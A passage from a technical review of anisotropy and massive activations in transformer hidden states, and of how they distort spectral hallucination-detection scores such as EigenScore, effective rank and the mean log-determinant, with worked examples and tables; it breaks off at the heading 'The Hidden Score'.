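The number k, known as the participation ratio, is 1 if all the variance lies in one direction and d if it spreads evenly across all d dimensions. For the cloud with variances 75 and 1, k is 1.03 and the IsoScore is 0.03. With variances 3 and 1, k is 1.6 and the IsoScore is 0.6.

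Rudman and colleagues tested IsoScore and four existing measures on artificial data for six properties, such as being unaffected by the mean and staying constant when the data rotate, and only IsoScore had all six. On real text, IsoScore stayed below 0.18 in every layer of GPT, GPT-2, BERT and DistilBERT, and it did not fall significantly with depth. The rise in anisotropy measured by average cosine therefore comes mostly from a growing mean rather than a narrowing spread around it. Because IsoScore does not change under rotation, the coordinate-by-coordinate test is needed to distinguish one dominant coordinate from a dominant direction that mixes many coordinates.

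Average cosine remains informative about a detector that does not subtract the mean. Suppose its m vectors all have length 1 and an average pairwise cosine of c. The largest eigenvalue of their Gram matrix G is at least vᵀGv for any vector v of length 1. Setting every entry of v to 1/√m gives

λ₁ ≥ 1 + (m − 1)c.

The eigenvalues sum to m, so the largest one holds at least a fraction c of the total. With an average cosine of 0.89, as in GPT-2's last layer, the largest eigenvalue would hold at least 89% of the total, however isotropic the data are around their mean.

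### Cosine against rank-based metrics

The distinction between a large mean and concentrated variance matters in practice when comparing texts. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) compared 19 similarity metrics on 19 models that turn a sentence into one vector. Some were ordinary language models, and others had extra training for comparing sentences. Parupudi scored each metric by the Spearman rank correlation between its similarity values for sentence pairs and the labels in seven datasets.

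Parupudi divided the models by the share of total variance in their largest coordinate. Nine had more than 1% there and ten had less:

| | Above 1% | Below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Average correlation with cosine | 0.324 | 0.602 |
| Average gain from the best alternative metric | 0.055 | 0.001 |
| Average gain from comparing ranks | 0.053 | 0.000 |

The rank-based metric compares the order of the coordinates within each vector, so even an enormous value counts only as the highest rank. Metrics that add up absolute differences also did better than cosine in the first group, by 0.028 for the plain sum. Scaling every vector to length 1 hardly changed the gains, so they come from direction rather than length.

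The largest coordinate's share of variance predicted the gain with a linear correlation of 0.95, or 0.91 without GPT-2, an extreme case. Average cosine reached 0.69 and IsoScore about 0.55, although the three were closer when Parupudi correlated ranks instead. Individual models show why average cosine does worse:

| Model | Average cosine | Largest coordinate's share of variance | IsoScore |
|---|---|---|---|
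| GPT-2 | 0.996 | 41.1% | 0.002 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.572 | 15.0% | 0.002 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.466 | 3.2% | 0.004 |
| E5-large | 0.696 | 0.2% | 0.118 |
| all-mpnet-base | 0.016 | 0.3% | 0.222 |

E5-large, which has extra training for comparing sentences, has a higher average cosine than Qwen2.5 7B but no dominant coordinate, and it is among the models that gain almost nothing from switching metrics. A large shared mean by itself does little to distort the ordering of pairs. To test whether concentrated variance explains the alternatives' advantage, Parupudi removed the ten highest-variance directions from the nine affected models. This erased 87% of the advantage, while removing ten random directions erased only 10%.

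These results concern similarities between short, mostly English texts, not hallucination scores. But the affected models include Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, which are ordinary language models of the kind whose hidden states hallucination detectors use.

### Is anisotropy inherent to transformers?

Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) argue for the claim in their title, *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*. Anisotropy is often attributed to rare tokens, so they tested models that process characters or bytes, which should be much less affected. All of these models had a high average cosine similarity in at least one layer, and those that also predict characters or bytes seemed to have even higher values. Language isn't the cause either, since every layer of every speech transformer they tested averaged at least 0.2, as did some layers of most image transformers, with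 exceptions such as MiT. Most convolutional image networks, which generally don't use attention, were close to isotropic.

Godey and colleagues also found that an untrained BERT block always made its outputs slightly more similar to each other than its inputs were. When they added the same vector to all inputs to imitate a shared mean, attention became sharper, concentrating on fewer tokens. As BERT models trained, the average query and the average key of most attention heads gradually came to point in the same or opposite directions, while attention grew sharper. They suggest that training favours sharp attention and produces anisotropy in the process.

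The alignment of the averages cannot fully explain how attention sharpens. A component that all keys share adds the same amount to each of a query's scores, and attention weights depend only on the differences between scores, so the sharpening must involve differences between keys. Godey and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational and that they have not shown sharp attention to be impossible without anisotropy.

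In *Anisotropy is Not Inherent to Transformers*, Machina and Mercer (2024) find that the large Pythia models have isotropic embedding spaces. They attribute this to the final layer normalization, which these models optimize for isotropy during training. They also report that anisotropic models do not develop as earlier theories predicted.

One family of isotropic transformers shows that transformers can work without anisotropy, though it remains very common. This counterexample is less reassuring for hallucination detectors, which usually read a middle layer, before the final normalization. Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues found that large Pythia models do develop massive activations in their middle layers.

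Anisotropy doesn't require attention either. ELMo is anisotropic without it, and so is Mamba, which carries a running state from token to token. *Lost in State Space* (2026) reports that Mamba's final states for ten unrelated sentences had an average cosine similarity of 0.9999. The average was only 0.453 when each sentence was represented by the mean of the same model's outputs over all tokens, so the choice of vector within a single model can matter as much as the architecture.

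Further training can also raise or lower a model's average similarity. In *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025), letting Sheared-Llama 1.3B attend to later as well as earlier tokens raised it in all layers. Adding unsupervised contrastive training, which pushes the vectors of different texts apart, lowered it the most.

### Token frequency and the optimizer

The explanation based on rare tokens starts from the model's last step. The model compares the final hidden state h with an embedding eᵢ for each token i in the vocabulary and turns the inner products into probabilities pᵢ. A step of plain gradient descent then changes each embedding by

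η(1 − pᵢ)h for the correct token and −ηpᵢh for every other token,

where η is the learning rate. A rare token is almost never the correct one, so nearly every step pushes its embedding away from h. In the earlier literature, this "common enemy" effect makes the embeddings drift together in one direction. Many models use the same embeddings for their input, so the drift would enter the residual stream at the start.

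*Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, 2025) shows that this account is incomplete. Suppose three tokens have probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the first is correct. With η = 1, a plain gradient descent step changes their embeddings by 0.3h, −0.2h and −0.1h, which sum to zero. The changes always sum to zero because the probabilities sum to one, so plain gradient descent never moves the average embedding.

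Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, does move the average. It divides each update by the square root of a running mean of squared gradients. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk found this running mean to be roughly proportional to how often the token occurs. If the third token is 100 times rarer than the other two, its steps become 10 times larger relative to theirs. In simplified form, the changes are now 0.3h, −0.2h and −1.0h, so the average shifts away from h.

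Their remedy uses a single average of squared gradients for all embeddings. In a model with 760 million parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, it reduced the length of the mean embedding from 73% of the average embedding length to 1%, and test loss fell from 2.68 to 2.65. This is good evidence that Adam causes the shared mean in the embedding matrix, but weaker evidence about middle layers, where the hidden states also contain what the blocks have added.

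Token frequency may affect anisotropy in other ways too. In *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) tracked token embeddings late in training. In the Pythia and SmolLM2 models, the embeddings of frequent tokens moved less than those of rare ones, with a correlation of about −0.5 between log frequency and movement. The relation was weak or absent in EuroBERT, whose training data are balanced across languages. They argue that when frequent tokens appear only in a tight cluster, the model learns little of the curved structure of the space around them, and training then amplifies a few nearly flat directions. In support, they found that directions estimated from the activations captured an unusually large share of the gradient.

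Ordinary training settings also change the spectrum. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) reports that larger batches consistently raise effective rank and weaker weight decay substantially lowers it, but neither has a consistent effect on performance. Two equally capable models can therefore differ in effective rank because of how they were trained, so a spectral score cutoff chosen on one model may not suit another.

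## How one dominant direction changes each statistic

A token with massive activations makes one eigenvalue of a Gram matrix far larger than the rest, and so does a mean vector that all hidden states share. The mean log-determinant depends on that eigenvalue only through its logarithm, but matrix entropy, effective rank and the count within a factor τ measure every other eigenvalue relative to it.

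### How large the top eigenvalue must be

Let h₁ be the hidden state of a token with massive activations and h₂, …, hₘ the other columns of H. For any vector u of length 1, Σᵢ (hᵢ · u)² is the total squared length of the columns along u, and the largest eigenvalue λ₁ = σ₁² is the highest value this sum can take. Pointing u along h₁ therefore gives a lower bound:

λ₁ ≥ ‖h₁‖² + Σᵢ ‖hᵢ‖² cos² θᵢ, summed over i ≥ 2,

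where θᵢ is the angle between hᵢ and h₁. The top eigenvalue is at least the massive token's squared length plus the squared projections of all other tokens onto it.

Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, proved this bound and derived its consequences for matrix entropy. Write M for the massive token's squared length, R for the total squared length of the other tokens, and a for the fraction of R that lies along h₁. The eigenvalues sum to M + R, so the top one holds at least a share

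p = (M + aR) / (M + R)

of the total. If its actual share is q₁, the entropy splits exactly into two parts:

matrix entropy = b(q₁) + (1 − q₁) · E, with b(q) = −q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q).

Here E is the entropy of the remaining eigenvalues after dividing them by their sum, so it measures how evenly they are spread. Since E cannot exceed ln(m − 1), the entropy of the full spectrum is at most b(p) + (1 − p) ln(m − 1) when p is above 1/m. This bound goes to zero as p approaches 1, however evenly the remaining eigenvalues are spread.

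In the earlier example of one massive token and 100 ordinary ones in Llama 2 7B, p is 0.989 even with a = 0, so the matrix entropy is at most 0.12 nats (using natural logarithms). The maximum for 101 tokens is 4.62 nats.

The eigenvalues other than λ₁ add up to at most R, so none of them exceeds R, and the count is 1 whenever M > τ²R. In the Llama example, this condition holds for τ up to about 9.3. Raimondi and colleagues prove a more general limit: the count is at most τ² times the ratio of the eigenvalues' sum to the largest eigenvalue. When one eigenvalue dominates, that ratio is close to 1, so the limit is close to τ² and much looser than the condition on M and R.

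### Compression valleys

Skean and colleagues found that matrix entropy often falls steeply in a model's middle layers and recovers near the end, a pattern known as a compression valley. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues set out to show that massive activations cause it. They ran Pythia 410M and 6.9B, Llama 3 8B, Qwen2 7B, Gemma 7B and Bloom 1.7B on the 7,500 school math problems in the GSM8K training set. At each layer, they recorded the matrix entropy over all tokens and the length of the first token's hidden state.

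The length of the first token's hidden-state vector typically jumped by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, and the entropy dropped at the same layers. Layer-to-layer changes in the two quantities had an average correlation of −0.9. In each model, the jump occurred at the same layer regardless of the input (layer 5 in Pythia 410M). Code, web text and harder mathematics gave similar curves. So did Llama 3 70B, Qwen2 72B and GPT OSS 120B, though these three were tested on a single prompt. In Pythia, the pattern appeared around training step 1,000 and persisted.

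In the middle layers of Pythia 410M, the measured entropy was almost equal to its theoretical upper bound, and setting a = 0 loosened the bound only slightly. The low entropy in these layers comes almost entirely from the length of one token's hidden-state vector, not from other tokens' vectors aligning with it.

To test causation, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed the feed-forward block's output for only the first token at the layer where the massive activations arise, which in Llama 3 8B is the first layer. The length of the first token's hidden state then stayed within a factor of two of the other tokens' hidden states, and the entropy remained between 0.4 and 0.5 instead of dropping to 0.02. (These values are given in bits in the paper's text, but the entropy is labeled as normalized in the plots, so they can be compared with each other but not with the nats used here.) The attention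 sinks also disappeared. Pythia 410M and Qwen2 7B build up their massive activations in more than one stage. Removing a single stage weakened the compression, and removing all of them eliminated it. The researchers also capped the massive values in Pythia 410M at various limits. They report in the text that entropy rose as the values shrank, but report the opposite in the plot's caption.

Gemma 7B starts with very long vectors for all tokens and reaches the same state when its early layers shrink every vector except the first token's. The ratio M/R grows as it does in the other models, and the entropy depends on this ratio rather than on M itself.

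The proof assumes a single massive token. With n massive tokens, the matrix is close to rank n, so its entropy is at most slightly above ln n. A more important limitation for hallucination detection is that the correlation of −0.9 is across layers of the same model, not across answers. A layer with very low entropy could still rank answers correctly if small differences in entropy tracked whether the answers were true.

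### One very long token

The four statistics respond unequally to one dominant direction, as a small example shows. Nine tokens whose hidden states are perpendicular to each other and have length 10 give a Gram matrix with nine eigenvalues of 100. Adding a tenth token whose hidden state is perpendicular to the others and has length 1,000 adds an eigenvalue of 1,000,000 and leaves the other nine unchanged. The table also gives the results for 99 ordinary tokens.

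| Statistic | 9 ordinary tokens | With the long token | 99 ordinary tokens | With the long token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean log-determinant | 4.61 | 5.53 | 4.61 | 4.70 |
| Matrix entropy | 2.20 | 0.01 | 4.60 | 0.10 |
| Effective rank | 9.0 | 1.6 | 99.0 | 19.7 |
| Count, τ = 10 | 9 | 1 | 99 | 1 |

The long token raises the mean log-determinant and lowers the other statistics. Detectors usually treat a high value of any of these statistics as a sign of hallucination, so the token makes an answer look less reliable by the mean log-determinant and more reliable by the others.

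The long token distorts matrix entropy more than effective rank because matrix entropy uses eigenvalues instead of singular values. The long token's singular value is 100 times that of each other token, but its eigenvalue is 10,000 times as large. With nine ordinary tokens, the entropy is 0.0092. By the formula above, only 0.0020 of this comes from the spread of the ordinary tokens, and the other 0.0072 depends solely on the long token's share of the total.

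The mean log-determinant changes by (1/m) ln(1,000,000/100) = 9.21/m, where m is the number of tokens, including the long one. The change is 0.92 for m = 10 and 0.09 for m = 100, so the same token shifts the score of a 10-token answer ten times as much as that of a 100-token answer.

### A vector shared by all answers

When a detector compares sampled answers, the dominant direction is of a different kind, because all the vectors contain the same large component. Suppose ten answers to one question share a component of length 50, and each adds a deviation of length 1 that is perpendicular to the shared component and to the other deviations. The uncentred Gram matrix has one eigenvalue of 25,001 and nine of 1. If the answers disagree more and the deviations double in length, the largest eigenvalue becomes 25,004 and the other nine become 4.

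Subtracting the average answer removes the shared vector. *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* (2026) writes out the general relation, which in the notation used here is

(1/m) HHᵀ = C + h̄h̄ᵀ.

The uncentred matrix is the covariance matrix C plus a rank-one term from the mean h̄, so the two are equal only if the mean is zero. The table compares both versions, with α = 0.001 in the log-determinants.

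| Statistic | Uncentred, deviations of 1 | Uncentred, deviations of 2 | Sample-centred, deviations of 1 | Sample-centred, deviations of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean log-determinant | 1.01 | 2.26 | −0.69 | 0.56 |
| Matrix entropy | 0.004 | 0.014 | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| Effective rank | 1.39 | 1.74 | 9.00 | 9.00 |
| Count, τ = 10 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 9 |

The mean log-determinant rises by 1.25 with or without sample-centring. The shared vector adds about ln(25,000)/10 = 1.01 to both uncentred values, so it cancels in their difference. Sample-centring therefore does not improve a detector based on this statistic here.

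The uncentred effective rank rises only from 1.39 to 1.74. *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-based Uncertainty* (2025) treats effective rank as the number of distinct meanings among the answers, with a value of 1 for complete certainty. By that measure, ten answers that all deviate in different directions would have between one and two meanings. So when the answers share a large vector, the absolute value is misleading, although it still rises with disagreement.

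Sample-centring has a drawback too. It removes the shared vector, which gave matrix entropy, effective rank and the count a reference for the size of the deviations. These three statistics ignore overall scale, so after centring they do not change when the deviations double. Centring helps them if uncertainty adds directions, but it discards the signal if uncertainty makes the deviations longer in the same directions.

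### When the ranking survives

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a dominant component does no harm if it adds the same amount to every score or compresses all scores by the same increasing function. Effective ranks of 1.39 and 1.74 separate two groups of answers as well as 2 and 9 would. The count is an exception because it takes only whole values. In the example above, both sets of answers have a count of 1, and no later rescaling can separate them.

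The dominant component does harm when its size varies between answers for reasons unrelated to truth. If the ten answers in the previous example shared a vector of length 25 instead of 50 and had deviations of length 1, their effective rank would be 1.74, exactly as if the deviations had doubled. The mean log-determinant would fall by only 0.14, whereas real disagreement raises it by 1.25. The length of the shared vector could easily differ between questions on different subjects.

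Massive activations at the first token vary less. Sun, Chen and colleagues measured only 5.5% variation between texts in Llama 2 7B, and Shi and colleagues found that the length of the first token's hidden state in Qwen3 4B was stable across inputs and middle layers. Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues also report low variance across inputs.

The effect of a 5.5% increase in the long token's length depends on the statistic. In the first example, lengthening that token from 1,000 to 1,055 raises the mean log-determinant by 0.01. It lowers the matrix entropy from 0.0092 to 0.0083, which is a large change relative to what the ordinary tokens can contribute. To lower the entropy that much with the long token unchanged, the nine ordinary tokens would have to collapse to the equivalent of 3.5 equally used directions. The effect on effective rank is between these two, equivalent to a drop from 9 directions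 to about 7.

Nor does a perfectly constant token guarantee the right order, because its share also depends on the other tokens. Consider two answers that contain the same token of length 1,000:

- One has nine ordinary tokens of length 10, all perpendicular, as before.
- The other has 99 ordinary tokens of length 10 that use just three perpendicular directions, 33 tokens in each.

Without the massive token, the short answer has the wider spread, with an effective rank of 9 against 3 for the long answer and a matrix entropy of 2.20 against 1.10. Including the massive token reverses the order, giving the short answer an effective rank of 1.59 against 1.78 and an entropy of 0.009 against 0.066. This happens because the ordinary tokens of the long answer have a larger total squared length, so the massive token's share is smaller. When one token dominates like this, matrix entropy mostly measures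 R/M, the ratio of the ordinary tokens' total squared length to the massive token's squared length. If M is constant, R/M is proportional to the number of ordinary tokens times their average squared length.

A massive token distorts the statistics most when it appears in some answers but not others. This can happen if a detector uses only answer tokens from a model such as Mixtral, where punctuation and words like "and" can carry massive activations. Mao and colleagues found that these activations appear only once the gating channel's value is extreme enough, so a small change in context could add or remove one. In a ten-token answer like the one in the first example, replacing an ordinary token with a massive one would raise the mean log-determinant by 0.92 and cut the matrix entropy from 2.30 to 0.01.

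### Answer length

A constant component's weight most often varies because answers differ in length. Suppose a correct answer has nine ordinary tokens with a mean log-determinant of 4.61, and a false answer has 49 with a mean of 4.91. Adding the token whose hidden state has norm 1,000 to each answer raises the means to 5.53 for the correct answer and 5.08 for the false one, so the detector ranks them in the wrong order.

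A shared mean vector has a similar effect when the columns are tokens. If m tokens share a vector of length 50 and have perpendicular deviations of length 1, the mean log-determinant is (1/m) ln(2,500m + 1), ignoring α. This is 1.01 for 10 tokens and 0.12 for 100. A detector that always samples ten answers avoids this because its matrix is the same size for every question. Effective rank and the count depend on length even without a dominant direction, since neither can exceed the number of tokens. Raimondi and colleagues acknowledge this for the count and suggest calibrating it separately for different lengths.

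Part of the experiment by Yeats and colleagues shows how strong such effects can be. Besides wrong numbers, they tested four other kinds of faulty response, two of which changed the length considerably. One repeated the answer several times with inconsistent numbers, and the other broke off early. The table gives the AUROC for the most severe version of each, at the best layer.

| Subject | Repeated: mean log-determinant | Repeated: matrix entropy | Cut short: mean log-determinant | Cut short: matrix entropy |
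|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Years of events | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.33 |
| Counting words | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.50 |

An AUROC of 0.00 means every faulty response scored below every correct one. Yeats and colleagues conclude that different statistics capture different types of hallucination. Response length is a simpler explanation for at least part of the pattern. The mean log-determinant was lower for longer responses, as expected from the 1/m term, while matrix entropy was mostly higher. Massive activations can't explain the whole pattern, because repeated text also produces nearly parallel hidden states, and the resulting small eigenvalues lower the mean log-determinant.

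Length also matters in ordinary question answering. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) tested detectors on answers by Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Mistral 7B Instruct to questions from three standard datasets, with another language model judging correctness. Wrong answers tended to be longer. The table gives each score's correlation with answer length and its average AUROC when the prompt included five worked examples. EigenScore is the mean log-determinant that Chen and colleagues compute across sampled answers.

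| Score | Correlation with length, Llama | Correlation with length, Mistral | AUROC, Llama | AUROC, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EigenScore | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.747 | 0.694 |
| Effective rank | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.678 | 0.697 |
| Mean log-determinant of one answer | −0.19 | 0.31 | – | – |
| Length of one answer | – | – | 0.671 | 0.693 |
| Average length of sampled answers | – | – | 0.721 | 0.713 |

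Token count does about as well as effective rank in both models. For the mean log-determinant of one answer, the comparison includes only results without worked examples, where its AUROC averaged 0.52 for Llama and 0.54 for Mistral. Of the three spectral scores, this one was the least related to length and the closest to chance. Three scores are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern is consistent with much of the signal coming from length.

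The 1/m term can't explain EigenScore's high correlation with length, because EigenScore's matrix always has one column per sample. Longer answers probably leave more room for the samples to differ. These differences may reflect real uncertainty, so a correlation with length doesn't by itself prove that a score is worthless.

The effect of length on a measured AUROC depends on the dataset. *Self-Attention as Transport* (Dahlem, Maniloff and Misiura, 2026) reports correlations between length and hallucination of +0.70 in HaluEval, −0.13 in TruthfulQA and −0.21 in MedHallu. Across four groups of HaluEval answers divided by length, the proportion of hallucinations ranged from a few percent to about 99%. A score that only grows with length would have an excellent AUROC on HaluEval and a worse-than-chance AUROC on MedHallu. The paper traces the problem in hidden-state scores to centring and normalization,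 and notes that a centred mean log-determinant over n tokens contains a term proportional to log(n − 1).

Dahlem and colleagues therefore compare answers only within groups of similar length. They also subtract any remaining linear relation between score and length within each group, then average the groups' AUROCs. This lowered the AUROC of some spectral features by as much as 0.28. Most of their experiments concern attention matrices, so this figure does not apply directly to hidden states. The correction can be used with any score, but it works poorly where nearly all short answers are correct and nearly all long ones are false, because few pairs of correct and false answers have similar lengths.

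### The regularizer α

The constant α = 0.001, which keeps the mean log-determinant finite when an eigenvalue is zero, can change how answers rank. Sample-centring always produces at least one zero eigenvalue, which contributes ln(0.001)/m = −6.91/m to the score. This contribution is the same for every question if m is always 10, but it adds another length effect if the columns are the tokens of answers with different lengths.

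The effect of the constant α depends on the scale of the hidden states. Eigenvalues have the units of squared activations, so multiplying all hidden states by 10 multiplies the eigenvalues by 100, while α does not change. In the example with ten answers, the small eigenvalues are 1 and 4, and α has little effect. Dividing every vector by 100 reduces them to 0.0001 and 0.0004. Adding α then gives 0.0011 and 0.0014, and the rise in the uncentred score falls from 1.25 to 0.22, although the geometry is identical.

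Such differences in scale occur in practice. Hidden states grow with depth, so the same α has more influence in an early layer than in a late one. The scale also depends on how the covariance matrix is defined. A program that computes the covariance between answers by averaging over the coordinates may divide by d − 1, which is 4,095 for a typical model with d = 4,096. The small eigenvalues in the example would then be about 0.0002 and 0.0010, and the rise would be 0.42.

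A larger α can change how answers rank as well as compress their scores, because it raises the logarithms of small eigenvalues more than those of large ones. For example, without α, a matrix with eigenvalues 1 and 0.000001 has a mean log-determinant of −6.91, lower than the −5.76 of a matrix with eigenvalues 0.01 and 0.001. With α = 0.001, the first matrix scores higher, at −3.45 compared with −5.36. Two studies that both use α = 0.001 may therefore rank the same answers differently if their hidden states have different scales. Setting α to a fixed fraction of the average eigenvalue would remove the dependence on scale, but a massive token would then raise α for the whole matrix.

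### Numerical precision

A dominant eigenvalue can also make the small ones impossible to compute accurately, because standard methods compute every eigenvalue with a rounding error roughly proportional to the largest. In the common 32-bit format, the relative rounding error is about 6 × 10⁻⁸, so Llama 2 7B's top eigenvalue of about 8.8 million leads to errors of around 0.5 in every eigenvalue. Any eigenvalue well below 0.5 is then mostly noise, and an α of 0.001 is far too small to hide the error. A small eigenvalue may even come out negative, which leaves its logarithm undefined.

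The 16-bit format float16 fails earlier because its largest value is about 65,500. Squaring a single activation of 2,557 gives 6.5 million, so the Gram matrix would contain infinities.

One simple remedy is to compute the singular values of H directly, without forming the Gram matrix. The largest value is then about 3,000, rather than an eigenvalue of 8.8 million, and the error in each singular value is about 0.0002, which corresponds to an eigenvalue of about 3 × 10⁻⁸. The other is to use the 64-bit format, which reduces the error in the Gram matrix's eigenvalues to about 10⁻⁹. *OpenHalDet* uses 64-bit numbers for both the covariance matrix and its decomposition. It raises any singular value below 10⁻¹² to 10⁻¹² before taking the logarithm. This floor should rarely matter, because the α of 0.001 added beforehand keeps the exact values well above it. Switching to 64 bits prevents the detector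 from losing more digits, but it cannot restore those the model lost when it computed the hidden states in a 16-bit format.

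## What the published scores feed into the spectrum

The published spectral scores use different vectors to build the matrix. EigenScore and effective-rank uncertainty use one vector from each of several sampled answers, while the Hidden Score and D-Score use one vector per token of a single text. Their developers rarely tested how outliers affect the scores, so most conclusions about this exposure are deductions from the formulas, the printed examples and earlier measurements of hidden states.

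### EigenScore

Chen and colleagues sample ten answers to a question and take the hidden state of each answer's last token at the middle layer. With these ten vectors as the columns of Z, the score is

EigenScore = (1/K) log det(ZᵀJZ + αI), where K = 10, α = 0.001 and J is the feature-centring matrix.

A high score indicates a hallucination. Feature-centring keeps whatever the ten answers have in common. The pipeline also clips extreme activations, which raised AUROC by about one percentage point.

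Chen and colleagues chose the layer and token by experiment. With LLaMA-7B on CoQA, a dataset of conversational questions, layers near the middle worked much better than the first and last ones. The last token of the middle layer also worked better than the average over all tokens.

The table gives the AUROC for LLaMA-7B on four question-answering datasets, alongside that of a simpler method that averages the word overlap between pairs of sampled answers.

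| Dataset | EigenScore | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 0.804 | 0.748 |
| SQuAD | 0.815 | 0.749 |
| Natural Questions | 0.765 | 0.738 |
| TriviaQA | 0.827 | 0.826 |

The spectrum helps most on CoQA and SQuAD, where the reference answers are longer, and adds almost nothing on TriviaQA, where most answers are one or two words.

### What the printed eigenvalues reveal

Chen and colleagues also report the eigenvalues for eleven questions they asked LLaMA-7B. When asked who had won the most Stanley Cups, the model gave the same wrong answer, the Detroit Red Wings, all ten times. The largest eigenvalue was 5.235, the other nine were 0.001, and the score was −2.63.

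These numbers answer three questions about the implementation:

- The logarithms are base 10, since natural logarithms would give −6.05.
- The shared vector does stay in. Subtracting the average answer from ten identical vectors would leave nothing, and all ten eigenvalues would be 0.001.
- The program probably divides by d − 1, as standard covariance functions do. Without such a division, each vector would have a squared length of only 0.52, or a typical entry of 0.011. The median in Llama 2 7B, a close relative, is about 0.2. Dividing by 4,095 implies a typical entry of about 0.7, which is more plausible.

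If the third deduction is right, α = 0.001 corresponds to a squared length of about 4 in the original units.

The next table shows seven of the eleven questions. The effective ranks and the shares come from the printed eigenvalues after subtracting α.

| Question | Different wordings among the answers | EigenScore | Largest eigenvalue | Its share of the total | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
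| Most Stanley Cups | 1 | −2.63 | 5.23 | 100% | 1.0 |
| A good that can replace another | 2 | −2.40 | 5.11 | 97% | 1.5 |
| Whom the US won independence from | 3 | −2.23 | 4.47 | 93% | 2.0 |
| Who said "I will not go quietly" | 6 | −1.61 | 3.33 | 73% | 4.3 |
| Second book in a fantasy series | 6 | −1.41 | 2.09 | 54% | 5.4 |
| Where the body absorbs iron | 7 | −1.40 | 3.72 | 76% | 5.0 |
| Where a highway starts and ends | 9 | −1.05 | 3.32 | 73% | 6.5 |

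The largest eigenvalue, which mostly reflects the shared vector, makes up between 54% and 100% of the total. But the score includes only a tenth of its logarithm, which contributes between 0.03 and 0.07 in these examples, while the scores range from −2.63 to −1.05. The shared vector therefore has little effect on the scores here, even though feature-centring leaves it in.

The number of eigenvalues above 0.001 has a much larger effect on the score. In all eleven examples, it equals the number of different wordings among the answers. The same question followed by the same words always produces the same hidden state, so a repeated answer adds no new direction. Each eigenvalue left at 0.001 contributes −0.3 to the score, whereas an eigenvalue of 0.1 contributes −0.1.

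For short answers, EigenScore is thus partly a count of different strings. The answers to the fourth question include "robert f. kennedy" and "robert f kennedy". The smallest eigenvalue above the floor, 0.005, probably reflects the missing full stop. This eigenvalue raises the score by 0.07, as much as the shared vector contributes in the Stanley Cup example.

Implementations weight this count differently. LM-Polygraph's *Source code for lm_polygraph.estimators.eigenscore*, a third-party version, keeps feature-centring and α = 0.001 but doesn't divide by d − 1, so α is about 4,000 times smaller relative to the other eigenvalues. *Hallucination Detox* (2024) standardizes the embedding matrix, then approximates EigenScore without building the covariance matrix. The standardization would remove the shared vector if applied to each coordinate across the answers, but not if applied to each answer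 across its coordinates.

### If an answer ends in a massive activation

None of the eleven examples shows signs of massive activations. If the last tokens had carried values like those of Llama 2 7B, the largest eigenvalue would have been around 21,500 instead of 5. Their absence is expected, because the first token belongs to the prompt, and a prompt with examples or instructions usually contains the first period or newline too.

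Models such as Mistral 7B are more exposed because other punctuation can also carry massive activations. Suppose nine answers read "electors" and the tenth reads "electors." with a massive activation at the full stop. If that activation were as large as in Llama 2 7B, it would add an eigenvalue of about 2,150 and raise the EigenScore from −2.63 to −2.00. An ordinary second wording raised the score to only −2.40 in the example about replacement goods.

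Effective rank would react differently, rising only from 1.0 to 1.2 for the ten near-identical answers. But if one of the varied answers about iron ended in such a token, effective rank would fall from 5.0 to about 1.5, while EigenScore would rise. A single full stop could therefore make the same answers look more uncertain by EigenScore and almost certain by effective rank. How often this happens depends on where generation stops and whether the program removes trailing punctuation.

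### Effective-rank uncertainty

*Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-based Uncertainty* uses the same kind of input as EigenScore, taking the hidden state of the last token in each of ten sampled answers at the exact middle layer. The score is the effective rank of the uncentred matrix of these states, computed from its singular values divided by their sum, with no regularizer.

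The definition also allows several layers per answer, so with m₁ answers and m₂ layers the matrix would contain m₁ × m₂ vectors. Since the norm of hidden states grows with depth, later layers would have more weight.

The main experiments used TriviaQA, SQuAD, Natural Questions and the biomedical dataset BioASQ. An answer counted as correct if it had enough word overlap with the reference answer. The table gives the average AUROC over the four datasets. Discrete semantic entropy, included for comparison, uses a second model to group the sampled answers by meaning and measures how evenly they are spread across the groups.

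| Model | Effective rank | EigenScore | Discrete semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 0.7641 | 0.7623 | 0.7588 |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 0.7546 | 0.7517 | 0.7474 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.7766 | 0.7710 | 0.7747 |

Effective rank beats EigenScore in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, but the average gains are between 0.002 and 0.006. The results may be so close because the two scores rank questions similarly. Computed from the LLaMA-7B eigenvalues, both scores put the seven questions in the same order, except that the fifth and sixth are swapped.

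The close match is also indirect evidence about outliers. Effective rank depends much more on the length of the shared vector than EigenScore does. Doubling that length in the iron example would lower the effective rank from 5.0 to about 3.7, below that of the fourth question. The EigenScore would rise by only 0.06, which would not change the question's position in the EigenScore ordering. If the length of the shared vector varied a lot between questions for reasons unrelated to truth, effective rank should detect hallucinations less well than EigenScore, but it doesn't. So the shared vector seems to do little harm to detection at the last token of a middle layer in these models and datasets.

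The absolute values of the effective rank are harder to interpret as counts of distinct meanings. In the independence example, LLaMA-7B answered "britain", "england" or "great britain", three names for roughly the same answer, yet the effective rank is 2.0. In the iron example, the answers name about three places in the body, and the effective rank is 5.0. The shared vector lowers the effective rank and differences in wording raise it, so a match with the number of meanings would be partly luck.

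### The Hidden Score

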